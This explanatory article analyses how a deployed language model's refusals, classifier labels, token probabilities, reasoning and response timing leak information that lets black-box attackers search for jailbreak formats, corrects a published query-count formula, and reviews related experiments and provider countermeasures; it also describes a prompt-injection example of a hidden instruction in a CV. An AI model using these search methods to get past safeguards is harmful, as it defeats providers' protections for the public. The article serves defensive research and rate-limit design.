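# How probing a deployed AI model's responses can reveal working jailbreak formats, and how providers detect and limit it

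## What a deployed model's responses reveal about its safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards exist to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Companies that sell access to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train the models to refuse harmful requests and add further checks. Most people who try to get past these safeguards cannot see the model's weights or code. They can only send inputs, read the outputs, and try again. Security researchers call this black-box access.

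A sender can learn a little about where a model's safeguards lie from each refusal, blocked answer or helpful answer. By adjusting each input based on the last reply, they can search for one that gets past the safeguards.

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of attacks and defences, distinguishes three levels of access to a model. A black-box attacker sees only the model's responses, a gray-box attacker also gets limited signals such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, and a white-box attacker has the model's parameters. In practice the provider decides which case applies, since some services return those probabilities to any customer who asks for them.

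People probing a model usually look for a format, which is the reusable structure, framing or markers of an input, as distinct from the request it carries. In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that many black-box jailbreaks keep the harmful goal intact and only reorganise how the input expresses it. A working format is more useful to an attacker than a single harmful answer because it may also work for other requests. A format that works across many different harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.

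Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two terms are often confused. In a prompt injection, someone places text in the material a model processes so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter has done nothing wrong, and the candidate may never use the system directly. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the target is the provider's own policy.

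Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, insists that it is different from jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people say one when they mean the other. By his test, which the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection occurs only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text. The US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking under direct prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks. Willison (2026), in his collected posts on jailbreaking, calls this a misclassification.

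### The path of a request

A request to a commercial model passes through several checks, and each can leave a trace in the reply. The order below is typical, although some providers use a different order or run the checks in parallel.

A safety classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful text, checks the input first. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the answer through a group of such classifiers on its Azure OpenAI service. If the input classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice or an error instead of an answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, one developer posted the full error, which described the prompt as potentially violating the usage policy and suggested trying a different one.

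If an input passes, the software combines it with any documents or web pages involved and, usually, a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the application's developer wrote and the user does not see. The user cannot observe this step directly, but its effects appear later in which parts of the combined sequence the model acts on.

The model then responds, and may itself refuse. A refusal looks like ordinary text, such as an apology or an explanation, rather than an error. The response may also fall between a refusal and an answer. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training its models to refuse towards what it calls safe completions, where the model gives as much help as it safely can. OpenAI reported that this improved both safety and helpfulness over refusal-based training. A partial answer is presumably harder for an outsider to interpret than a flat refusal because it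 does not clearly show whether the request was allowed or blocked, though it also contains more text.

An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. According to Willison, the Constitutional Classifiers that Anthropic described in 2025 score the output at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and can stop it partway. If the answer is being streamed, the user sees it break off. Yin and colleagues instead assume that the system holds back the answer until the check has finished, so the user sees either a whole answer or a refusal.

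Finally, the provider may hand the flagged request to a fallback model, which is usually less capable. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other.

How easily a caller can tell different kinds of refusal apart depends on the provider, and Anthropic gives callers a good deal of information. Its *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds: a classifier stop, which carries its own label; an error for input that fails validation; and a refusal in the model's own words. The classifier stop also comes with a short explanation and, usually, the policy area that triggered it, such as cyber or biological harm. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic told developers that a classifier stop came with no additional message. Anthropic's documentation is not entirely consistent. In a billing guide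 for Claude Fable 5, the company describes classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as arriving under the same label, with the category field showing which classifier acted.

Token probabilities and visible reasoning can also reveal information, apart from whether the model refuses. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among them, and some services report these probabilities. They show how close the model came to writing something else, which can differ between two refusals with identical wording. Visible reasoning, which some models write before they answer, can show more because it may include reasons why a request seems acceptable or not. Anthropic has a refusal category for requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and offers summaries instead. That rule may be meant to stop competitors from copying the model as well as to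 prevent jailbreaks.

Response time can also hint at safeguards. OpenAI tells developers that it may delay a streamed response while it runs additional checks on a user who is potentially violating its policies. If the check fails, no text appears. Anthropic notes that when one of its models declines before writing anything and a fallback takes over, the wait for the first data includes the declined attempt. A pause can therefore mean that something in the request or the account triggered a safeguard, but timing is a noisy signal, partly because busy servers also cause delays.

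*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats answer text, token probabilities and visible reasoning as parts of one observable signal, and finds that attacks need fewer queries when a provider exposes more of it.

### What there is to learn

These observations can reveal two quite different things about a system. One is the boundary: which inputs the safeguards let through and which they stop. Yin and colleagues write the attacker's aim as choosing an input Q, which produces a response R, so as to maximise

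Pr[ DEF(Q) = Pass and JUDGE(R) = True ]

Here DEF is the defence's decision and JUDGE is a test of whether the response is harmful. An attack succeeds only if both conditions hold. An input can fail because the classifier caught it, or get past the classifier and still fail because the model refused, misunderstood or answered uselessly. In the setting Yin and colleagues study, the attacker sees only the final outcome. A service that labels its refusals by type also reveals which condition failed, even when the model produces no harmful text.

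Passing the checks is also a poor measure of an attack's success. Hong and colleagues found in their own tests that a low success rate sometimes meant the model could not carry out the disguised request, not that it was safer. An attacker reading the replies has the same difficulty telling whether a failure reflects the model's inability or its safety.

A model's responses can also reveal which text the application treats as instructions and which as data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many security vulnerabilities to the mixing of data with commands. One is SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database engine can never interpret the user's text as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent because they only predict the next token in a sequence.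 He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

An outsider therefore has no written grammar to discover, but can see the model's tendencies in ordinary use. For example, a translation tool given a paragraph that contains a question might translate the question, treating it as data, or answer it, treating it as an instruction. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose research Willison summarises, found that models judge which part of a prompt a passage belongs to more by its style than by the markers around it. When they rewrote the inserted text in a different style but kept the meaning, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%. Such a large effect from a change most readers would barely notice is good evidence that format matters separately from content.

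### Oracles in cryptography and image recognition

An oracle is a system whose answers to chosen inputs reveal something it was meant to keep hidden. Cryptographers were studying oracles long before chatbots existed. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher described an attack on servers that used RSA encryption with a padding standard called PKCS #1. Padding is filler that brings a message up to a fixed length, and the standard required the padded block to begin with two particular bytes. Some servers returned a distinct error when a decrypted block did not. An eavesdropper who had recorded an encrypted message could alter it in a calculated way, send it to the server, and learn from the response whether the altered version decrypted to a block that began with those bytes. Each altered version that did narrowed the range of numbers the original message could be. After roughly a million queries, the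 eavesdropper could recover the message without the key.

Serge Vaudenay showed in 2002 that a padding check in another common encryption mode, CBC, let an attacker recover messages one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so a 16-byte block takes at most about 16 × 256 = 4,096 queries. Guessing the whole block at once could take 256^16, or around 3 × 10^38. Almost all of this reduction comes from the attacker learning about each byte separately. Hiding the error message was not enough to prevent the attack. In 2003, Brice Canvel, Vaudenay and two colleagues used the server's reply times to attack a system that encrypted its error messages.

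Image classifiers are a closer precedent for language models, because their decision boundary is learned rather than written by hand. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's final label, without probabilities. Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge published a well-known version in 2017. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels wrongly and moves it in small random steps towards the picture the attacker wants to disguise, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The search in effect follows the boundary until it reaches an image that looks to a person like that picture but still gets the wrong label. The attack takes many queries, but it needs only the label from each one.

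The comparison with language models holds for the basic mechanism but is weaker in other respects. A padding check gives the same answer to the same input every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attacker has to estimate how often an input works instead of relying on one refusal or success. The padding rule also comes from a published standard, whereas a model's refusal boundary comes from training and can depend on context. OpenAI has told users that whether they see a safety notice may depend on recent account activity as well as the request, and Anthropic warns that continuing a conversation after a classifier stops it, without removing the offending turn, leads to further refusals. Two people sending the same words may therefore be testing different boundaries.

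The provider can also move the boundary during an attacker's search, or end the search. OpenAI reserves the right to change its enforcement criteria, and describes cutting off an organisation's access to GPT-5 if high-risk requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days. David C writes that prompt injection attackers will probably have to refine their attack, so failed attempts can give them away early. Some detection methods build on this by comparing new queries with stored ones.

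The precedents are still not reassuring, because a padding attack has to recover one particular secret, while a jailbreak search can stop at any input that works, and there may be a great many. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher whose 2024 remarks Willison quotes, said that researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years on defending image classifiers and made very limited progress, and that language models are a harder problem.

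### Why a provider cannot stay silent

Providers can reveal less about their safeguards by saying less in each reply. They don't do this more thoroughly because safeguards also block honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that benign cybersecurity, beneficial life-sciences and ordinary machine-learning work can all trigger its classifiers. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that the filter blocked a French sentence about whether a chatbot should address users formally or informally, and labelled it sexual content of medium severity. The label was plainly wrong, so the developer could see immediately that the filter had misfired. If the response had been blank, they might have spent days looking for a bug in their own code.

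Providers also need reports about blocked requests. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people whose legitimate work keeps getting blocked to send in the exact safety message they received, along with the model and the time. It also advises anyone with an allowed request to try again with a narrower scope and less unnecessary detail, but warns that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. This advice is reasonable for a biologist, but it unavoidably invites people to send a revised input and see how the model responds.

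Fallbacks raise the same difficulty, because a customer who pays for one model and silently gets answers from a weaker one may draw wrong conclusions from the results. When OpenAI began rerouting some GPT-5.3-Codex requests, only an early test version of the software notified users. OpenAI promised in *Cyber Safety* to add the notice to the other versions within days. Some users were presumably rerouted in the meantime without knowing.

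Anthropic tells users when it refuses a request, but it charges for certain refusals that arrive before any output. It says this is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. As of September 2026, it charges for these refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives. In other categories, it would too often charge honest customers for its classifiers' mistakes.

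## Theory: how many queries a search needs

Charging for refusals or capping the number of queries only deters an attacker who needs a lot of them. Kaneko and Baldwin offer a formula for how many that is. They claim that an attacker who wants to learn some hidden property of a system, and to be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. I(Z;T) is the leaked bits per query, meaning the average information, in bits, that one response gives about the property. *Spore* (2026), a study of extracting private data from language models, uses the formula unchanged. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, recommends it as a guide to rate limits.

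The formula is roughly right about how the number of queries depends on leakage. But its proof contains an error, and an attacker sometimes needs far fewer queries than the stated minimum.

### The quantities in the formula

T is the hidden property, such as whether a provider has a certain safeguard switched on. Z is everything the attacker sees in one response. N is the number of queries, and ε is the error rate the attacker will tolerate.

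I(Z;T) is the mutual information between Z and T, which measures how much seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about T before the response arrives, and H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no property with even odds has an entropy of one bit. A response that reveals the property leaks the whole bit, and one that is independent of T leaks none.

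Suppose a flag, such as a particular refusal notice, appears in 60% of responses if the safeguard is on and in 40% if it is off. The attacker starts out thinking that both states are equally likely. Any single response, with or without the flag, moves them from even odds to 60:40. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p is the binary entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

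and for 60:40 odds it comes to about 0.971 bits. Each response therefore leaks 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits. If the attacker accepts an error rate of 1%, then log₂(1/0.01) is about 6.64, and the formula gives a minimum of 6.64 / 0.029, or about 229 queries.

### The proof and its error

Kaneko and Baldwin let the attacker choose each input based on all earlier responses. They define I_max as the leakage from the most revealing input available and use it in the denominator.

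The proof starts from the chain rule for mutual information. The information in N responses is the sum of what each one adds to those before it. If no response can add more than I_max bits, N responses give at most N × I_max bits.

They then apply Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to error. Someone who guesses T must make mistakes at a certain rate as long as they remain uncertain about it. For a yes-or-no property with even odds, it gives

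h(ε) ≥ 1 − N × I_max

which rearranges to

N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I_max

This is not the result that Kaneko and Baldwin state. To get to theirs, they observe that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε), which is true for error rates below one half, and conclude that N × I_max must be at least log₂(1/ε). That does not follow. Replacing h(ε) with something larger makes the inequality weaker, and all it gives is

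N × I_max ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε)

In the example the right-hand side is about −5.6, so an attacker who sent no queries at all would satisfy it.

A counterexample shows that the conclusion is false as well as unproven. Suppose each response reveals T exactly, so that it leaks one bit. The attacker then learns T with certainty from a single query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for a 1% error rate and 20 for one in a million.

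The formula also overstates the total information from the responses, because later responses increasingly repeat what the attacker already knows. At 0.029 bits each, 229 responses would add up to 6.6 bits about a property that contains only one bit.

The Fano bound for the example is (1 − 0.081) / 0.029, or about 32 queries. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give this form for two possibilities and warn that the more common simplified version is meaningless in that case. The bound is valid here but weak, because it never exceeds 1 / 0.029, or about 34 queries, no matter how certain the attacker wants to be, even though greater certainty takes more evidence.

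The formula does hold for some other targets. If T can take K equally likely values, Fano's inequality gives

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

For a 1% error rate, this exceeds Kaneko and Baldwin's stated minimum once K reaches about 211. Their formula therefore gives a valid but very low minimum for extracting a hidden system prompt, which could be any of an enormous number of strings. However, they treat jailbreak success as a yes-or-no property, and the formula fails for such properties.

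The paper extends the result to properties on a continuous scale by holding the required precision fixed as ε shrinks, but the bound from its own inequality then levels off at a constant. The bound grows like log₂(1/ε) only if the attacker also demands finer precision as ε falls.

The chain-rule step also has a smaller problem. Scarlett and Cevher caution that when someone chooses queries adaptively, earlier answers change the odds of each possibility, so the starting odds may not apply to later queries. Kaneko and Baldwin measure I_max at the starting odds, but an attacker might first work out which of several safeguards is responding and then pick an input that leaks much more than it would have at the start. To cover this case, I_max would have to be the largest leakage at any state of knowledge the attacker could reach.

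### Where the logarithm comes from

Hypothesis testing, a branch of statistics, provides a better account. It can be used to calculate how many observations someone needs to tell which of two distributions produced them. In the example, the flag appears 60% of the time under one distribution and 40% under the other.

Each flag multiplies the odds that the safeguard is on by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each response without a flag divides them by 1.5. The attacker therefore only has to track the difference between the number of flagged and unflagged responses. An error rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, which requires a difference of 12, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. Each further tenfold increase in the odds adds a little under six to the required difference, so the number of queries grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

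Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses this same procedure, collecting observations until the evidence for one side passes a threshold. If the true rate is 60%, the lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per query on average, so reaching 12 takes about 60 queries. The exact average is 59, because a few runs (fewer than 1%) end with a lead of 12 in the wrong direction.

Kaneko and Baldwin use the same test to argue that an attacker can match their minimum. In the example, the attacker beats it by a factor of almost four. They went wrong by confusing two measures of how far apart the distributions are. The speed of the sequential test depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per response in favour of the true state:

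D = Σ p₁(z) log₂(p₁(z) / p₀(z))

Here p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of seeing response z in the true state and in the other state. In the example, D is 0.117 bits, and the test takes roughly log₂(1/ε) / D queries. Kaneko and Baldwin equate I(Z;T) with the average of D taken in both directions, which would make it 0.117 bits as well. For two equally likely states, I(Z;T) is instead the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is about a quarter of D for weak signals and never more than half. When ε is small, the sequential test therefore needs on average no more than about half the stated minimum number of queries.

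Wald's theory also supplies a real minimum. Any procedure that errs at most a fraction ε of the time in either state needs, on average, at least

(1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) / D

queries, or about 56 in the example. This limit grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, as it should. It also covers adaptive attackers, provided that D is the largest value that any available input gives, because D compares the two states directly and does not depend on the attacker's current odds.

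An attacker who fixes the number of queries in advance needs more than one who can stop early. Counting flags and going with the majority takes 133 queries to bring the error rate down to 1%. That is still far below 229, so the formula overstates the number needed even without early stopping. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, proved that log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T) observations are always enough for the best test with a fixed number of observations when the two states are equally likely. An attacker who sends 229 queries is therefore sure to reach the 1% target, but may well need far fewer.

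| Calculation for the example, with ε = 0.01 | Queries |
|---|---|
| Minimum stated by Kaneko and Baldwin | 229 |
| Majority count over a fixed number of queries | 133 |
| Sequential test, on average | 59 |
| Wald's lower limit on the average | 56 |
| Fano bound | 32 |

These figures are optimistic for the attacker because both tests require knowing the 60% and 40% rates beforehand. An outsider would usually have to estimate them, and the provider could change them in the meantime.

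Even so, the number of queries needed remains roughly inversely proportional to the leakage. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) cites an earlier result that, for weak signals and equal odds, the number of observations needed is log(1/ε) divided by the Hellinger divergence, up to a constant factor. The Hellinger divergence is another measure of how different two distributions are, and when the odds are equal it is within a constant factor of I(Z;T). Halving the leakage therefore roughly doubles the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments fit this pattern.

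Pensia and colleagues' main contribution covers the case where one state is rarer than the other, and the number of queries needed can depend on which one is rare. Suppose a flag sometimes appears in one state and never in the other. A single flag is enough to identify the state with flags, however rare that state is. But if the state without flags is the rare one, the attacker must see a run of responses with no flag before concluding that it holds, and the rarer the state, the longer the run must be.

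In *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012), a good strategy's expected number of queries has two main parts when there are many possibilities. Finding the right possibility takes roughly the initial uncertainty divided by the information per query, much as in Fano's inequality. Confirming it takes further queries, roughly the logarithm of the penalty for a mistake divided by a Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012), the number of queries grows logarithmically for fixed, sequential and adaptive strategies, but with different constants.

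### Inferring a property and finding an input

All the calculations so far concern a fixed fact about the system. Someone looking for a jailbreak format wants an input that works, which is a different problem.

Kaneko and Baldwin's set-up does not clearly separate the two. They define T as something the attacker computes from the model's reply, such as whether the attack succeeded, so T can change with every input. In their preprint, they assumed that each query came with its own independent pair of Z and T, but they dropped this assumption in the NeurIPS version. Their proof requires a single T that stays the same throughout, because otherwise earlier responses reveal nothing about later ones.

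Consider an attacker who tries unrelated inputs, each with a probability p of working. The chance that all N of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so pushing the failure rate down to ε takes about

N ≈ ln(1/ε) / p

attempts. If one input in 1,000 works, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average, and about 4,600 to have a 99% chance of success. Each response fully reveals whether that particular input worked, which amounts to h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits. Putting this into Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives a minimum of only about 580. So the stated minimum is almost four times too high for inferring the hidden property in the earlier example, and about eight times too low for this blind search.

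The number of queries a search needs depends on how much each failed attempt reveals about inputs the attacker has not tried. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate formats works. If each failure rules out only the format tested, the attacker needs about 500,000 attempts on average. If each response instead ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 attempts would be enough. Scarlett and Cevher use Fano's inequality to derive the general rule that identifying one of M possibilities takes roughly log₂ M yes-or-no answers.

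Medical laboratories get close to this efficiency through group testing, which Scarlett and Cevher also analyse. A laboratory mixes samples from many patients and tests the mixture to see whether any of the patients has the disease. A jailbreak attacker usually cannot put 1,000 formats into one query and learn whether any of them would work.

Attackers can sometimes use the resemblance between inputs. If a partial answer or a change in token probabilities suggests that an input came close to working, similar inputs become more promising than dissimilar ones. The padding attacks on encryption gained most of their speed in a comparable way, by learning about each byte separately. How much resemblance helps with a language model has to be tested, because it depends on whether inputs that seem close to working are actually similar to ones that work.

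The search is also easier than finding one particular format, because any working input will do. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for cases where an approximate answer is enough. It replaces log₂ M with log₂(M/n), where M is the number of possibilities and n is the most that a single guess can cover. If a guess covers 1,000 possibilities out of a million, the search has to resolve about 10 bits of uncertainty instead of 20.

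An attacker could also succeed on the first try by luck while learning almost nothing about the safeguards, so no bound on information leakage can rule this out.

### What a provider can conclude

MBZUAI proposes that providers treat leakage as a budget. If a service leaks I bits per query and allows N queries an hour, an attacker can learn at most N × I bits an hour. This is a reasonable way to compare designs. Halving either number should about double the time needed to infer a fixed property, though the rule is accurate only to a constant factor.

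This estimate is not a safe basis for choosing a limit. Suppose a provider with the leak in the example allowed 200 queries per account, believing that an attacker needs 229. An attacker using a majority count needs only 133, and one using a sequential test usually needs far fewer. After only 31 queries, a majority count is already right about 87% of the time. An attacker may be happy to act on that, particularly if a wrong guess means only one more failed attempt. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts, in which case the limit on each account no longer bounds N.

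Dividing the stated minimum by four would roughly correct it only for weak signals, because the formula can be further off for strong ones. Rare but unambiguous signals are especially hard to account for. For example, a message that appears in 1% of responses in one state and never in the other leaks only about 0.005 bits per query on average, but the attacker knows the state as soon as the message appears once. Providers should therefore measure average leakage and also look for responses that can occur in only one state.

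Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sudden change in the attacker's position. They write that an attack takes about 1/ε queries with almost no leakage, and that even a small leak reduces this to log(1/ε). Their abstract instead calls the almost-no-leakage case quadratic. Their theorem supports neither version, because its formula is logarithmic in 1/ε for any leakage above zero, and the number of queries falls smoothly as leakage rises. They also advise keeping leakage below one bit per query, but a response can never leak more than one bit about a yes-or-no property, so the advice rules out almost nothing for jailbreak success as they define it. On this theory, there is no safe level of disclosure to aim for, and each reduction in leakage proportionately increases the number of queries an attacker needs.

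Shortening responses does not necessarily reduce leakage by much. Richter and colleagues show that reducing each observation to a bare verdict before combining them can raise the number of observations that suffices in their analysis, which then grows with the inverse square of the original divergence instead of the inverse. But Pensia and colleagues show that a well-chosen two-valued summary increases the number of observations by at most a logarithmic factor, up to a constant. The effect depends on whether the summary keeps the part that distinguishes the two states. A provider that replaces a long explanation with a short code may withhold very little information if the code still identifies which safeguard acted.

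Leakage also has no single value for a whole service. It depends on the property the attacker wants to learn and the inputs they choose, so an average over ordinary traffic could badly understate what a determined attacker would see. Kaneko and Baldwin also estimate leakage with methods designed to approach the true value from below. They call this conservative, but underestimating leakage makes an attack seem to need more queries than it does, so a provider relying on the estimate could set its rate limit too high. They acknowledge that their estimates are approximations, and that response times and caching can leak information the estimates don't capture.

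The article also concedes that a high theoretical query requirement does not protect a model if the moderation classifier is weak. Even in a blind search, where failures reveal nothing, 44 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success if one attempt in ten succeeds. A provider that cuts the success rate to one in 1,000 raises that number about a hundredfold without changing what it discloses.

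## Laboratory measurements of what each visible signal is worth

Kaneko and Baldwin also attacked seven language models and counted the queries needed. An attacker who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The experiment is good evidence that both signals greatly reduce the number of queries a search needs. The exact counts are less reliable, and they are a poor guide to how many queries an attack on a current commercial service would take.

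### How the experiment worked

The targets were three sizes of the open model OLMo 2, two versions of Meta's Llama 4, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-4o mini. The paper labels this last model GPT-4, but it is a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model from July 2024.

The attacker had three tasks. The first was to extract a hidden system prompt, and the second was to jailbreak the model using requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions. For the third, called relearning, Kaneko and Baldwin used an unlearning method to remove particular Wikibooks articles from models, and the attacker then tried to recover each article from its title alone. In describing the set-up, they say they tested GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only on the jailbreak task, but they later say they averaged every model's results over all three.

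A jailbreak counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation service flagged the response in any of its harm categories. In the other two tasks, the recovered text had to score at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

Kaneko and Baldwin ran the attacks at four levels of disclosure: answer text alone, text with token probabilities, text with reasoning, and text with both. GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 do not reason before answering unless asked, so Kaneko and Baldwin told them to think step by step. For these models, the comparison therefore mixes the effect of the attacker seeing the reasoning with the effect of the model producing it. Reasoning aloud may make a model easier or harder to jailbreak even if no one reads the reasoning.

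They also compared non-adaptive and adaptive searches. In the non-adaptive search, the target model repeatedly paraphrased a starting request, and the attacker sent the paraphrases without using the replies. In the adaptive searches, the attacker used each reply to choose the next input. One adaptive method scored small changes to the input by how much they increased the model's likelihood of complying. The other had a second language model read each reply and rewrite the request, so a provider could try to mislead that model by replacing refusals with deceptive answers. Every search stopped after 2,000 queries if it had not succeeded.

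### The query counts

Kaneko and Baldwin's paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. The figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen queries come from the abstract. In the conclusion, they write that the median number of queries for a jailbreak fell from thousands to tens, and MBZUAI also gives the starting figure as thousands. The experiment had a cap of 2,000 queries, so it could not have measured a typical count of several thousand, and "about a thousand" is safer. In the results section, they report that both signals together reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor of ten, which is less than the abstract implies for reasoning alone.

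The 2,000-query cap may also shrink the measured difference. A search that would have needed 10,000 queries counts as at most 2,000 in an average, and such long searches are most likely when the attacker sees only text.

Token probabilities help because a single reply can show how close the model came to complying. With only text, the first adaptive method had to estimate this by sampling replies repeatedly. It is not clear how Kaneko and Baldwin counted these trials. They say the method tests every candidate token at each position in part of the input, but these models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens or more. If each test used one query, the first position alone would exceed the cap. They must have tested only a small selection of tokens or counted queries in some other way.

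### What a slope of −1 means

To compare the results with their formula, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of queries N against the leaked bits per query I, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. The slope β of that line is the exponent in

N ∝ I^β

At a slope of −1, doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. At −0.3, doubling reduces it by only about 19%, and at 0 it makes no difference.

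| Model | Slope, adaptive search | Slope, non-adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The adaptive slopes are all within 0.03 of −1, which is close for seven quite different models. Kaneko and Baldwin say that none differs significantly from −1 at the 5% level, but their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. With up to 21 separate tests, one such result could easily arise by chance.

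Some of the other p-values are harder to explain. The paper describes each one as the smallest from a model's separate tasks, and reports 0.978 for OLMo 2 7B. If the true slope were −1 and the tests worked as intended, all three tasks would give p-values that high only about once in 100,000 times. The paper may have described the figure wrongly, or the regressions may overstate the uncertainty. Neither would change the slopes, but the significance tests add little support for them.

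The contrast with non-adaptive search is also weaker evidence than it looks for Kaneko and Baldwin's claim that attackers save queries by using the leaked information. As Kaneko and Baldwin note, a fixed list of paraphrases performs equally well whether or not the service returns token probabilities, because the attacker ignores them. A nearly flat line is therefore expected. The two groups also used different attack methods, and the adaptive ones might have done better for other reasons. A cleaner test would run one adaptive method twice, once with real feedback and once with feedback from unrelated queries.

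### How they estimated the leakage

The number of bits leaked per query can't be measured directly, so Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it with RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They kept its original weights fixed and trained two added layers to detect the relationship between what the attacker saw and whether the attack succeeded. They used three standard estimation methods and kept the highest result. These methods should underestimate the leakage, but with limited data any of them can overestimate it, and choosing the highest result makes an overestimate more likely.

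An error that multiplied every estimate by the same factor would move all the points sideways without changing the slope, but an error that differed between signals would change the slope. RoBERTa accepts about 512 tokens at a time, and a reasoning model can write thousands before it answers, so the estimates may be based on only part of the reasoning.

Differences in estimated leakage between the four levels might reflect how easily RoBERTa can process each signal, or how often attacks succeeded at each level, rather than how much information each signal adds. Whether a jailbreak succeeded depends only on whether the moderation service flags the reply, so anyone who has the full answer text can in principle work out the result. Probabilities and reasoning therefore cannot add information about whether that reply succeeded. They could still help the attacker choose the next input, but the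 estimates don't measure that.

A slope fairly near −1 can appear even when the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. If the success rate of a blind search rises from one in 1,000 to one in 30, the average number of queries needed falls from 1,000 to 30, while the information each reply gives about whether that attempt succeeded rises from 0.011 to 0.211 bits. A line through those two points has a slope of about −1.2. The measured slopes are closer to −1 than that, so blind search does not fully account for them, but a steep downward line alone does not show that attackers learned from their failures.

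The paper's conclusion also puts the extra leakage from probabilities or reasoning at about 0.5 bits per query, and says this cuts the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 100. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query, both figures can be true only if text alone leaks between about 0.005 and 0.06 bits, so little that another half bit multiplies the leakage by 10 to 100.

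### Making the output less random

In a second set of tests, Kaneko and Baldwin made the models' word choices less random. They lowered the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, from 1.0 to 0.3. They also lowered the nucleus threshold from 0.95 to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.95, the model picks only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%.

Less randomness reduced the estimated leakage and increased the number of queries an attack needed. The slope stayed near −1 at every setting, which implies only a proportional increase in attack effort, although the paper calls the increase exponential.

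The paper also reports that the points moved upwards in parallel as randomness fell. Attackers needed more queries even at the same estimated leakage, so leakage alone did not determine the number of queries. They may have needed more because a less random model gives nearly the same reply each time, which makes resending an input in the hope of a lucky answer less useful.

MBZUAI warns that reducing randomness can make output repetitive and sometimes dull for ordinary users, and Kaneko and Baldwin describe their lowest settings as stress tests outside the normal range for commercial products. Reducing randomness works as a defence only if the provider controls the temperature, because an attacker who can choose it will raise it.

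### What providers now show

Developers cannot get token probabilities from OpenAI's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature, nucleus threshold and token probabilities whenever a model's reasoning is on, and they cannot turn reasoning off on these two models.

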